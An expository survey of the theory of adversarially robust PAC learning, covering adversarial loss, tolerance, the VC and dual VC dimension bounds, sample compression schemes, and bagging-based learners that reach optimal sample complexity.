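# Tolerance in adversarially robust learning: bounded adversaries, black-box queries and certification

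## The robust learning problem and its vocabulary

Adversarially robust learning is the part of machine learning concerned with classifiers that stay correct when an attacker alters their inputs. A classifier is any rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "abnormal" or "normal" to a medical scan. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that alterations too small for a person to notice could change how neural networks classified images, and they called the altered inputs "adversarial examples". Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues point out in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) that spam filters had faced similar attacks much earlier. They distinguish evasion attacks, which change inputs after training, from poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data. Robust learning, as the term is used here, deals only with evasion, so the training data are assumed to be uncorrupted.

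Practitioners mostly defend their models by adversarial training, which means fitting a model to attacked copies of its training examples. The theory starts with the more basic question of how many training examples any method needs to produce a model that withstands attacks on unseen inputs.

### Learning without an attacker

The theory extends probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An unknown probability distribution P generates pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label, 0 or 1. The learner receives m independent pairs, called the training sample, and outputs a classifier. The learner also has a hypothesis class H, a set of classifiers that represents the user's guess about what sort of rule will work. It only has to do about as well as the best classifier in H.

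The ordinary loss of a classifier on a pair is 1 if it gives the wrong label and 0 otherwise, so its expected loss is its probability of error on a fresh pair. A learner PAC-learns H if, for any ε and δ between 0 and 1 and any distribution P, a large enough sample makes its expected loss at most ε above the lowest in H, with probability at least 1 − δ. The δ allows for an unlucky sample. The sample complexity is the number of examples that suffices. In the realizable setting, some hypothesis in H has zero expected loss, so the learner's expected loss must be at most ε. The agnostic setting assumes nothing about the data, so even the best hypothesis in H may make many mistakes.

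Thresholds on a line are the standard small example. The threshold classifier h_t labels every number x ≥ t as 1 and every smaller number as 0. Suppose the true rule is a threshold at some unknown t\*. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) picks the hypothesis in H with the lowest loss on the training sample, which here can be any threshold above the largest example labelled 0 and no higher than the smallest example labelled 1. The chosen threshold can have error above ε only if no example falls in a strip of probability ε immediately to the left or immediately to the right of t\*. The probability that all m examples miss a given strip is (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). There are two strips, so ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough. For an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, that is 106 examples.

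There are infinitely many thresholds, but they can label a given set of points in only a few ways, which keeps the number of examples needed to learn one small. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label, but no threshold gives 1 to the smaller of two points and 0 to the larger. Intervals, which give label 1 to everything between two ends, have VC dimension 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one. The number of parameters is a poor substitute for VC dimension, because classifiers that take the sign of a sine wave with one adjustable frequency have infinite VC dimension.

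A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) gives the optimal sample complexity as on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting. ERM comes within a logarithmic factor of the optimal rate in the realizable setting and attains it in the agnostic setting.

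ERM is a proper learner because its output always belongs to H. An improper learner may output a predictor outside H, such as a majority vote of several members of H. The distinction hardly matters in ordinary learning, but *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly.

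### Adding the attacker

The theory describes an attacker by a rule U that assigns to every input x a set U(x) of inputs the attacker may substitute for x. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, call this rule the perturbation type. For images, U(x) might contain every image whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most some small amount. More generally, given a distance between inputs, U(x) can be the ball of radius r around x. The learner knows U in advance.

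The adversarial loss of a classifier h on a pair (x, y) is 1 if some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y, and 0 otherwise. Many papers call it the robust loss. A single such z is enough, however rare or hard to find, because the definition assumes the attacker can find any point in U(x). L(h; U) denotes the expected adversarial loss, which is the probability that a fresh pair has loss 1. Robust PAC learning is PAC learning with L(h; U) in place of the error probability, and the terms "realizable" and "agnostic" carry over. If U(x) contains only x, the attacker cannot change the input, and the problem is ordinary PAC learning.

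Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), the counterpart of ERM, picks the hypothesis in H with the lowest adversarial loss on the training sample. In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) regards practitioners' adversarial training as a heuristic for performing RERM. Theorists often treat RERM as an oracle, a subroutine the learner can call without accounting for its running time.

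If a training sample has label 0 at the numbers 1 and 3 and label 1 at 6 and 9, ERM can return any threshold t with 3 < t ≤ 6. Suppose the attacker can shift each number by up to 1. The example at 3 must then keep label 0 even if it moves to 4, and the example at 6 must keep label 1 even if it moves to 5, so RERM can return only a threshold with 4 < t ≤ 5.

Robust learning is easier for thresholds than for most classes. Whichever threshold the learner chooses, an attacker does the most harm by pushing examples labelled 0 as far right as possible and examples labelled 1 as far left as possible. The learner can therefore make those shifts in the training data and run plain ERM, so the earlier calculation still applies and 106 examples again suffice. This method fails for most classes because the most harmful point of U(x) depends on the classifier under attack. Montasser and colleagues note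 that one cannot in general recast robust learning as ordinary supervised learning with a modified class or loss.

### Misclassification and the margin area

An example (x, y) can incur adversarial loss because the classifier h misclassifies x itself or because x lies so close to the decision boundary that the attacker can move it across. Ashtiani and colleagues (2020) decompose the loss accordingly. The error region of h contains the pairs (x, y) with h(x) ≠ y, and the margin area of h contains the inputs x for which some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ h(x). The adversarial loss is 1 exactly when the example falls in at least one of the two, so L(h; U) is the probability of their union. This requires x to belong to U(x), so that the attacker may leave the input unchanged. Otherwise, a mistake on x itself might not count.

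With the threshold at 5 and shifts of up to 1, an input below 5 can reach the threshold if it is at least 4, and an input at or above 5 can drop below the threshold if it is less than 6. The margin area is therefore every x with 4 ≤ x < 6. Five labelled points show how the two parts combine.

| x | True label y | h(x) | U(x) | Misclassified? | In margin area? | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
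| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 3 | no | no | 0 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 to 5.5 | no | yes | 1 |
| 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 to 6.5 | yes | yes | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 6 to 8 | no | no | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 to 9 | yes | no | 1 |

The ordinary loss on these points is 2/5 and the margin area also accounts for 2/5, but the point at 5.5 counts toward both, so the adversarial loss is 3/5.

Checking whether h misclassifies x requires the true label and a single evaluation of h. Checking whether x is in the margin area requires no true labels, but it depends on how h behaves on all of U(x), which usually contains infinitely many points. If h is a threshold, evaluating it at the two ends of the interval is enough. If h is a classifier whose inner workings are hidden, there may be no finite set of points whose evaluation would be enough.

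### Which label counts after the attack

The adversarial loss compares h(z), the prediction at the attacker's chosen point z in U(x), with y, the label of the original input x. This makes sense if the true label stays constant within U(x), as when changing a few pixels in a picture of a cat leaves it a picture of a cat. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, treat this as part of what the user knows, because choosing U expresses the belief that all points in U(x) share the label of x.

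Where the belief is false, the loss can penalize a correct classifier. Suppose that the true rule in the table is the threshold at 5, and that the learner has found it exactly. The classifier h labels both 4.5 and 5.5 correctly, but the point at 4.5 still has adversarial loss 1, because the attacker can move it to 5.5, where h gives the label 1. Gourdeau and colleagues give a more extreme case, the parity functions, which report whether the number of 1s among certain bits of a string is odd or even. Flipping one of those bits always changes the answer, so against an attacker who may flip a single bit, a parity function has expected loss 1 even when it is itself the true rule.

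The rival notion compares h(z) with the true label of z. Gourdeau and colleagues call it "exact in the ball", and call the adversarial loss defined above "constant in the ball". Under the exact notion the true rule always has zero loss, as one would want. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, argue for this notion, which they call "error region", and list a third, which compares h(z) with h(x) and ignores true labels. They also show that the exact and constant notions coincide if small perturbations never change the true label, and that all three coincide if the classifier is also correct on the original inputs.

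Otherwise, neither of the two main notions is stricter than the other. Suppose the true label switches from 0 to 1 inside U(x), x is on the 0 side, and h predicts 0 throughout U(x). The loss is then 0 under the constant notion and 1 under the exact notion. In the earlier case at 4.5, the loss was 1 under the constant notion and 0 under the exact notion.

Under the exact notion, a learner cannot compute the loss from its data because it would need the true labels of unlabelled points. The constant notion needs only y and h, and it still makes sense in the agnostic setting, where there may be no true rule.

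The exact notion also makes learning from random examples nearly hopeless when the distribution is unrestricted. Gourdeau and colleagues consider strings of bits in which the first two bits always agree. The rules "copy the first bit" and "copy the second bit" then give identical labels on every string that occurs, so a learner cannot tell them apart from a sample of any size. But the rules disagree once an adversary flips either bit, so every classifier has exact loss of at least 1/2 when the truth is one or the other of the two rules, depending on the classifier. The same example is harmless under the constant notion, but only because both rules have adversarial loss 1, so any classifier does at least as well as the better of them.

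*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) describes the constant notion as more widely used, but adopts the exact notion because its problems put considerable probability near the decision boundary, where the assumption of constant labels is least plausible. The work on tolerance uses the constant notion and assumes that labels are constant within U(x).

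### Tolerance

Robust learning requires a loss within ε of the best possible under one particular U, for ε as small as the user likes. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, object that users rarely know which radius matters. Users believe that small perturbations should not change the label, but they don't know precisely what "small" means. The learner must therefore get as close as required to the best loss for a U that was chosen somewhat arbitrarily.

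Their remedy uses two perturbation types. The actual perturbation type U is what the output must withstand. The reference perturbation type V, with U(x) contained in V(x) for every x, sets the benchmark. Write opt(V) for the lowest expected adversarial loss under V that hypotheses in H can achieve. A tolerant learner must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier ĥ satisfying

L(ĥ; U) ≤ opt(V) + ε.

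When U and V are the same, this is robust learning as before. In the usual case, U(x) is the ball of radius r around x and V(x) is the ball of radius (1 + γ)r, where γ > 0 is the tolerance parameter. The data are tolerantly realizable if opt(V) = 0. Some learners also average their predictions over a smoothing perturbation type W, here a ball of radius γr. If the attacker moves x by up to r and the averaging moves it by up to another γr, the resulting point is still inside V(x).

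How much the learner gains depends on the data. Suppose the four examples at 1, 3, 6 and 9 are the whole population, each equally likely, and r = 1. With γ = 1/4, the reference radius is 1.25, and any threshold above 4.25 and up to 4.75 still has zero loss. Then opt(V) = opt(U) = 0, and the tolerant guarantee is as good as the original one. With γ = 1, the reference radius is 2. The example at 3 can now move up to 5 and the example at 6 down to 4, so every threshold fails on at least one of them and opt(V) rises to 1/4. A tolerant learner may then leave a quarter of the population open to attack at radius 1, although some threshold protects every example.

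In their 2025 paper, Ashtiani and colleagues describe the difference opt(V) − opt(U) as extra slack due to the user's ambivalence. That seems fair for a user who does not care whether the radius is r or (1 + γ)r. But the definition does not require the slack to be small, and a user who does care about r gets a weaker guarantee. The user's uncertainty is a reason to permit tolerance, but it does not show whether a learner needs any.

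### The question of need

Tolerance first attracted interest as a way to reduce the number of examples needed for robust learning. The general robust learner that Montasser and colleagues gave in 2019 could require a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension, so researchers looked for versions of the problem that needed fewer. Some versions allowed tolerance. Others limited how often the attacker may query the classifier, let the learner make queries of its own, or required robustness against most perturbations instead of all. In 2026, Montasser in August and Hanneke and Shaeiri in September proved bounds linear in the VC dimension without any of these relaxations. The relaxations can do more than save examples, however, so the remaining questions are which of them are still needed, for what purpose, and how much each weakens the guarantee.

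## Why robust learning seemed to need exponentially many examples

Before 2019, theorists justified RERM by uniform convergence, which means that, given enough examples, every hypothesis has nearly the same adversarial loss on the sample as on fresh data. The hypothesis that does best on the sample is then close to the best overall. In ordinary learning, uniform convergence holds if H has finite VC dimension. For robust learning, the argument requires finite VC dimension of the adversarial loss class, which contains, for each hypothesis h in H, the function that maps a labelled example to the adversarial loss of h on it. RERM then works with a number of examples roughly proportional to the VC dimension of the loss class. In 2019 Montasser and colleagues showed that the loss class can be vastly more complex than H, and that every proper learner can then fail.

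### A simple class that defeats every proper learner

I start with m inputs whose perturbation sets are balls that do not overlap, and I call each input the centre of its own ball.

 For every subset of the centres, create one hypothesis. It gives the label 1 everywhere except at one point near each centre in the subset, where it gives the label 0. No two hypotheses share an exceptional point. With centres at 0 and 10 and an attacker who can shift inputs by up to 1, the class could look like this:

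| Hypothesis | Points labelled 0 | Adversarial loss on (0, 1) | Adversarial loss on (10, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 10.1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0.2 and 10.2 | 1 | 1 |

The VC dimension of this class is 1. To label two points in every possible way, the class would need two different hypotheses that give 0 to the first point, one giving 0 to the second point and the other giving it 1. But at most one hypothesis gives 0 to any particular point. The last two columns contain every combination of losses, so the loss class has VC dimension at least 2. With m centres, the loss class has VC dimension at least m, while the original class still has VC dimension 1.

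A complex loss class rules out uniform convergence, but a learner might succeed without it. To show that proper learners fail, Montasser and colleagues use 3m centres and keep only the hypotheses that are vulnerable at exactly m of them. The data distribution is uniform over 2m of the centres, all with label 1, and the learner does not know which 2m. One hypothesis in the class is vulnerable only at the other m centres, so the problem is realizable.

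After seeing m examples, the learner must output a hypothesis with m vulnerable centres, and it does best to place them all among the centres it has not seen. If the examples are all different, 2m centres remain unseen, and half of these are among the 2m centres that occur in the data. On average, m/2 of the vulnerable centres therefore occur in the data, so the expected adversarial loss is 1/4. Repeated examples only increase this loss. Hence, for some choice of the 2m centres that occur, the loss exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

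This construction defeats a learner with m examples, but a learner with more examples might still succeed. Montasser and colleagues combine the constructions for all values of m into a single class, arranged so that hypotheses built for one value are useless on the data for another. The combined class still has VC dimension 1, but no number of examples is enough for a proper learner.

The perturbation sets here are ordinary balls, so the difficulty comes from hypotheses with isolated exceptional points. An improper learner can avoid it by taking a majority vote of any three of the hypotheses built for a given m. No two of these hypotheses share an exceptional point in the balls around its centres, so at most one of the three is wrong at any point there. The vote therefore gives the label 1 throughout those balls and has zero adversarial loss.

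### When RERM is enough

In 2020, Ashtiani and colleagues identified a condition under which these difficulties do not arise. Their margin class consists of the margin areas of all hypotheses in H. Let D be the VC dimension of H plus that of the margin class. If D is finite, RERM learns H robustly, even in the agnostic setting, using on the order of (D log D + log(1/δ))/ε² examples.

For each hypothesis, the proof takes the union of the error region and the margin area. The probability of this union is the hypothesis's expected adversarial loss. By a counting argument, the collection of these unions has VC dimension at most about D log D. A sample of the stated size therefore estimates all their probabilities to within ε simultaneously, which restores uniform convergence.

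For thresholds, the margin areas are intervals of a fixed length, which have VC dimension 2, so D = 3. But in the class on which proper learners fail, a centre lies in a hypothesis's margin area exactly when the hypothesis has an exceptional point near it. The margin areas therefore pick out every subset of the m centres, and in the combined class their VC dimension is infinite.

Linear classifiers meet the condition when the attacker is confined to a norm ball. Such a classifier labels x as 1 when a weighted sum w·x is at least some number b. An attacker who can move x a Euclidean distance r can change w·x by at most r times the length of w. The margin area is a slab around the decision boundary, extending a distance r to either side. Other norms change only the slab's width. A slab is the intersection of two half-spaces, and such intersections have finite VC dimension.

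Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) had already proved a sharper result in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*. For half-spaces in p dimensions, the loss class has VC dimension p + 1, the same as the half-spaces themselves, whenever the perturbation set is closed, convex and symmetric about the original input. The usual VC bound for half-spaces therefore still holds against such an attacker, and RERM suffices.

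### Learning by compression

For an arbitrary class of finite VC dimension, Montasser and colleagues needed a guarantee that did not depend on the loss class. They used sample compression schemes, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in the 1980s. A scheme of size k selects k examples from the sample and uses only those to reconstruct a classifier that is correct on the whole sample. For robust learning, the classifier must have zero adversarial loss on the sample.

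Thresholds with shifts of up to 1 have a robust scheme of size 1, which keeps the smallest example labelled 1 and puts the threshold 1 below it. If the examples at 1 and 3 are labelled 0 and those at 6 and 9 are labelled 1, the scheme keeps the example at 6 and returns the threshold 5, which labels all four correctly under any shift of up to 1. If no example is labelled 1, the scheme keeps any one example and labels everything 0.

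Compression leads to a sample bound because the examples left out act as a test set. Fix k positions in a sample of m. The classifier reconstructed from them does not depend on the other m − k examples, so if its expected adversarial loss exceeds ε, it passes all those tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−k). There are at most m^k ways to choose the positions. Adding up the probabilities shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every reconstructed classifier with zero loss on the sample has expected adversarial loss at most

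(k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

The argument does not require a simple loss class. For thresholds, with k = 1, it needs 199 examples to ensure a loss of at most 5% with 99% confidence, a modest increase over the 106 from the direct calculation.

### The improper learner, step by step

The remaining task is to find a robust compression scheme for any class of VC dimension d. The 2019 learner, which assumes the realizable setting, adapts a scheme that Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff published in 2016 for ordinary learning.

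The learner first runs RERM on every group of n training examples, where n is a constant multiple of d. The resulting predictors form a pool of candidate voters. Each voter is correct on every perturbation of the n examples that produced it, but may be wrong on some perturbations of the other training examples.

The learner then inflates the sample by replacing each example (x, y) with all the pairs (z, y) for z in U(x). A classifier that is correct on the whole inflated sample has zero adversarial loss on the original one. The inflated sample is usually infinite, so the learner removes redundant points. If exactly the same candidates classify two points correctly, any vote among the candidates is right on both or wrong on both, so the learner keeps only one.

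The learner then uses boosting, which combines many mediocre classifiers into a good one. In each round, it puts more weight on the points that earlier classifiers got wrong and looks for a candidate with weighted error below 1/3. Such a candidate always exists. By ordinary PAC theory, the inflated sample contains n points such that any hypothesis correct on all of them has weighted error below 1/3. Those points are perturbations of at most n original examples, and the candidate that RERM produced from those examples is correct on all n points.

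After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the voters are correct at every point of the inflated sample, so their majority vote is correct at every point too. Each voter may still be vulnerable on many examples, because its error of less than 1/3 is measured over individual perturbed points, and one misclassified perturbation of an example is enough to incur adversarial loss.

Each voter can be rebuilt from its n examples, so the vote is a compressed description of the sample, but this description grows with the number of boosting rounds. The learner therefore keeps only a small selection of the voters, chosen so that the share of correct votes changes by less than 1/18 at every point. Since 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, the majority remains correct everywhere. The number of voters the learner must keep depends on the dual VC dimension.

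### Where the dual VC dimension enters

A hypothesis class can be viewed as a table with a row for each hypothesis, a column for each input and the labels as entries. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of columns on which the rows show every possible pattern. The dual VC dimension, d\*, is the same quantity with rows and columns exchanged, that is, the size of the largest set of hypotheses for which every pattern of labels occurs at some input. It is 1 for thresholds, because no input gets 0 from the lower of two thresholds and 1 from the higher. It is 2 for intervals. The six ends of three intervals divide the line into at most seven pieces, too few for all eight patterns.

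Selecting voters resembles an opinion poll that must be accurate on many questions at once. Each input is a question, each voter answers it with a label, and the poll must come close to the true vote share on every question. This is uniform convergence with inputs in the role of hypotheses, so the number of voters needed is on the order of d\*. Each voter takes on the order of d examples to rebuild, and the compression size is on the order of d·d\*. The resulting sample complexity is on the order of

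(d·d\*/ε) · log(d·d\*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε.

The dual dimension also limits how many points remain after thinning, and therefore how many boosting rounds are needed, but the final selection of voters removes the number of rounds from the bound. If the attacker has at most k options at each input, boosting takes only about log(mk) rounds, so the learner can skip the selection. The bound then has log k in place of d\*, up to other logarithmic factors.

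Patrice Assouad proved in 1983 that d\* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) sketches a short proof. Suppose there were 2^(d+1) hypotheses for which every pattern of labels occurs at some input. Give each hypothesis a different string of d + 1 bits. For each position in the string, some input gets the label 1 from exactly the hypotheses with a 1 in that position. On these d + 1 inputs, each hypothesis's labels match its string, so all possible labellings occur. The VC dimension is then at least d + 1, which contradicts its being d.

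When the VC dimension d is 10, the dual VC dimension d\* can be at most 2,047. One class that reaches this limit has 2,047 hypotheses and one input for every subset of them, and exactly the hypotheses in the subset label that input 1. The hypotheses therefore receive every possible pattern of labels, so d\* = 2,047. The VC dimension is at most 10 because labelling 11 inputs in every possible way requires 2,048 hypotheses. It is exactly 10 because 1,024 of the hypotheses can be named with distinct ten-bit strings, and for each bit position there is an input that those hypotheses label with that bit. These ten inputs are labelled in every possible way. *An Agnostic Sample Compression Scheme for Squared Loss of Near-Linear Size* (2026) uses the same construction with 2^r hypotheses to obtain VC dimension r and dual dimension 2^r.

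The compression size is then about 10 × 2,047 = 20,470, ignoring constant factors. For a loss of at most 5% with 99% confidence, the compression bound requires about 6.4 million examples, compared with about 1,600 for a scheme of size 10. Many familiar classes have a much smaller d\*. For linear classifiers, d\* is about equal to d, so the compression size is near 100 and the bound requires about 20,000 examples.

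Montasser and colleagues extended the result to the agnostic setting by using RERM to find the largest part of the sample that some hypothesis fits robustly, and then compressing that part. The bound keeps its factor of d·d\* but grows with 1/ε². They did not offer the learner as a practical method. It calls RERM on the order of m^d times, and boosting takes time on the order of m^(d·d\*).

### Only an upper bound

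The 2019 theorem showed that d·d\*/ε examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, but not that any class needs that many. The lower bound in the same paper depends on the robust shattering dimension, which counts points that the attacker can reach from examples of either label, and for which H can robustly fit every choice of those labels. This dimension never exceeds d, so for VC dimension 10 the true worst case could have been anywhere from the ordinary rate to about two thousand times that.

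There was also reason to suspect that the exponential dependence came from the method of proof. The factor d\* measures how many voters it takes to describe a classifier by a few training examples, but a classifier can do well on fresh data without such a short description. The authors asked whether a better analysis or a different improper learner could make the dependence linear, and thought that progress on sample compression might help.

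Even for ordinary learning, the best compression size known at the time was exponential in d, although Sally Floyd and Warmuth had conjectured in 1995 that a size proportional to d was possible. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) reduced it to the order of d² log² d. This result does not transfer directly to robust learning, because an ordinary scheme applied to the inflated sample might keep perturbed points, and the learner cannot identify those perturbations from the original examples. By then, bagging had given a linear bound for robust learning without compression.

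### An optimal learner of unknown cost

Finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. If the attacker can turn any input into any other, only constant classifiers can be robust. In the realizable setting, one example then reveals which constant to choose, even if H contains every possible classifier. In *Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) looked for a quantity that would determine exactly which combinations of H and U are learnable.

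They first showed that the 2019 learner could be far from optimal. It is a local learner, meaning that it uses the perturbation sets of its training examples but ignores U elsewhere. In their counterexample, each pair of inputs has one with label 1 and one with label 0, and between them lies a third point that H can label either way. A coin flip decides which member of the pair the attacker can move to the third point. A local learner that has not seen the pair can only guess the third point's correct label, but a learner that consults U can determine it without any training examples. The class in this example has infinite VC dimension, so the result does not show that local learners are far from optimal on classes of finite VC dimension.

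The optimal learner uses a global one-inclusion graph. Each node is a dataset of n labelled examples that some hypothesis in H fits with zero adversarial loss. An edge joins two datasets that share n − 1 examples and differ in the last, if the two last examples have opposite labels and the attacker can move both to the same point z. A learner trained on the n − 1 shared examples can give z only one label, so it errs on the last example of one of the two datasets.

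Choosing a direction for every edge defines a learner, because the directions determine which dataset gets the correct label. If every dataset contains at most c examples on which this learner would err after training on the others, its expected adversarial loss after n − 1 examples is at most c/n. Conversely, any learner with low loss gives a way to direct the edges that keeps these error counts low. The best choice of directions therefore gives a nearly optimal learner. With 2n − 1 examples, its worst-case expected loss is at most four times that of any other learner with n examples.

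The graph also gives a dimension, the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has a count of at least n/3 however its edges are directed. H is robustly learnable under U exactly when this dimension is finite, and the sample complexity is proportional to it up to logarithmic factors, in both the realizable and agnostic settings.

This settled what determines the sample complexity but not how large it can be for a given VC dimension. The general upper bound on the new dimension came from the 2019 learner, so it was again about d·d\*. The 2022 paper conjectured that the right bound was proportional to d. In February 2025 Ashtiani and colleagues still described the known bounds as exponential in the VC dimension, and noted that the graph can be infinite and that no simpler characterization had been found. The 2022 paper had proposed a simpler characterization that avoids choosing directions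 and depends only on whether every example in every dataset of some finite part of the graph lies on an edge. Hanneke and Shaeiri listed that proposal as open in September 2026.

Montasser proved the conjectured linear bound in August 2026. No learner can improve on the 2022 learner's expected loss by more than constant factors, so the proof implies that the 2022 learner, known for four years by then, also needs only linearly many examples in the realizable setting.

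## How bagging removed the exponential bound without tolerance

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregation, runs one training method on many random resamples of the same data and combines the resulting classifiers by vote. Leo Breiman introduced it in 1996 as a practical heuristic. Larsen (2022) proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* that it attains the optimal sample complexity for ordinary learning on realizable data. In August 2026 Montasser showed that bagging also removes the exponential factor from robust learning when it runs RERM on each resample. Hanneke and Shaeiri independently reached the same rate with a different resampling scheme and a more elementary proof. They also obtained the optimal rate for agnostic data. Montasser discloses using the AI models ChatGPT and Codex to help develop several ideas and proofs, and Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main ideas came from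 a long exchange with ChatGPT and Fable 5, another AI model.

### The algorithm

Montasser's learner starts with n training examples and repeats three steps N times:

1. Pick a whole number t at random from n/4 to n − 1, and look only at the first t examples.
2. Draw t examples from these at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Run RERM on the drawn examples and keep the hypothesis it returns.

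The learner outputs the majority vote of the N hypotheses, with N on the order of d\* + log(1/δ), where d\* is the dual VC dimension. This vote may not belong to H, so the learner is improper. Unlike the 2019 learner, it never lists or reweights the perturbations of an example, because RERM handles them.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, binomial bagging, keeps each training example independently with probability 1/2 and runs RERM on the examples that remain. The exact form runs RERM on each of the 2^m subsets of the m training examples and weights the resulting hypotheses equally. With 100 examples there are more than 10^30 subsets, so a practical learner has to use a random sample of them.

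### Why the vote is harder to attack than the voters

A hypothesis from RERM withstands every attack on the examples in its own resample, but it may be vulnerable on many other examples. But to defeat the vote, the attacker needs a single point at which at least half of the voters are wrong. In the class on which every proper learner fails, no two hypotheses built for the same m share an exceptional point, so an attack at such a point succeeds only if RERM returned the same hypothesis on at least half of the resamples.

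Montasser's main lemma extends this idea to any class of VC dimension d. Suppose the attacker must commit to a rule φ before seeing the training data, and always moves x to φ(x) in U(x). Robust learning against this attacker is ordinary learning with φ(x) in place of x. The substitution cannot raise the VC dimension above d, and any hypothesis from RERM is correct at φ(x) for every training input x. By ordinary learning theory, the error is then on the order of d/n, up to a logarithm.

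An attacker who sees a single hypothesis first can do much more damage by tailoring φ to it. This advantage disappears against a vote of the hypotheses that RERM would return on all possible samples of size n. The share of these hypotheses that err at a point z depends on the data distribution and RERM, not on any particular sample, so the attacker could have worked out the most damaging φ in advance. By the lemma, the probability of drawing an example with a perturbation that fools at least a share θ of the hypotheses is at most on the order of d/(θ²n).

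The learner has only one sample, so Montasser applies the lemma to resamples of that sample and tests each example against the hypotheses trained without it. When n − 1 draws come from n examples, they miss a given example with probability at least 1/e, about 37%. If half of the hypotheses trained without an example err at one of its perturbations, then at least 18% of all the hypotheses err there. By the lemma with θ = 0.18, this can happen for at most a constant multiple of d of the n examples.

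Hanneke and Shaeiri prove a similar bound by counting. They take m examples that some hypothesis in H fits with zero adversarial loss. An example is hard if the binomial vote trained on the other m − 1 examples errs at one of the example's perturbations, and its weak point is one such perturbation. The number of hard examples is q.

- Half of all subsets leave out a given hard example, and at least half of the hypotheses trained on those subsets err at its weak point. So at least a quarter of all 2^m hypotheses err there.
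- The average hypothesis therefore errs at q/4 or more of the weak points. Since none can err at more than q, at least 1/16 of the hypotheses err at q/5 or more.
- Because H has VC dimension d, its members can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of errors on the q weak points when q ≥ d. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must then come from at least a fraction 1/(16(eq/d)^d) of all subsets.
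- A hypothesis is correct at the weak point of every example in its own subset. All subsets that produce this pattern must therefore leave out the same q/5 or more examples, and at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets do so.

Together these give 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d. The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially, so q cannot exceed 60d. For d = 1 there are at most q + 1 patterns, so the inequality becomes 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(q + 1), which already fails at q = 49.

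A sample of any size contains at most 60d hard examples. In a random sample of m examples, the last is no more likely to be hard than any other, so binomial bagging with m − 1 training examples has expected adversarial loss at most 60d/m.

### Where the dual VC dimension went

In the compression argument, each of the roughly d\* voters lengthened the description of the classifier, which raised the number of training examples needed. The leave-one-out arguments apply to the vote over all resamples without needing such a description, so adding voters does not increase that number.

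The dual VC dimension d\* matters again when the learner replaces the full vote with a random sample of voters. As in 2019, the sample needs on the order of d\* voters to approximate the full vote at every input, but each additional voter now requires only one more RERM call and no more data. To leave room for sampling error, Montasser first proves a stronger bound on the full vote: outside a set of examples with probability on the order of d/n, more than 3/4 of the vote is correct at every perturbation. The vote shares in the sample can then differ from those in the full vote by up to 1/8 without changing the outcome.

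Both papers must also convert a bound on the expected loss into one that holds with probability 1 − δ. They adapt a technique that Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues published in 2023, which trains a classifier on the first t examples for many values of t. Each classifier can be tested on example t + 1, which it was not trained on, and the many tests keep the classifiers' average loss close to its expected value. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's realizable learner, these classifiers take a majority vote. If the majority errs at some point, at least half of the classifiers err there, so the final loss is at most twice the average. Montasser picks t at random in the first step for the same purpose.

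### The optimal rates

For every class of VC dimension d and every perturbation type, the number of examples that suffices is on the order of

(d + log(1/δ))/ε for realizable data and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² for agnostic data.

Both papers prove the realizable rate, and Hanneke and Shaeiri prove the agnostic one. These are the optimal rates for ordinary PAC learning, which is the case where U(x) contains only x, so no smaller bound can hold for all perturbation types.

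The next table compares the bounds for d = 10 and ε = 0.1. It omits constants, logarithmic factors and the term for δ, so the ratios are more informative than the individual numbers.

| Setting | 2019 bound, d\* = 2,047 | 2019 bound, d\* = 10 | 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable | 204,700 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Agnostic | 2,047,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The first column of bounds uses the largest dual VC dimension possible for d = 10, and the second uses a value typical of linear classifiers. The constants are not negligible. With the explicit bound 60d/m, exact binomial bagging needs about 6,000 examples to guarantee an expected loss of 0.1 on realizable data, rather than the 100 obtained by ignoring the constant 60.

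Agnostic data need a different argument because RERM may err even on the examples in its own subset. Montasser reuses the 2019 reduction to realizable data, with bagging as the realizable learner. The excess loss is then at most √((d log² n + log(1/δ))/n) up to a constant, which still has a factor of log² n under the root.

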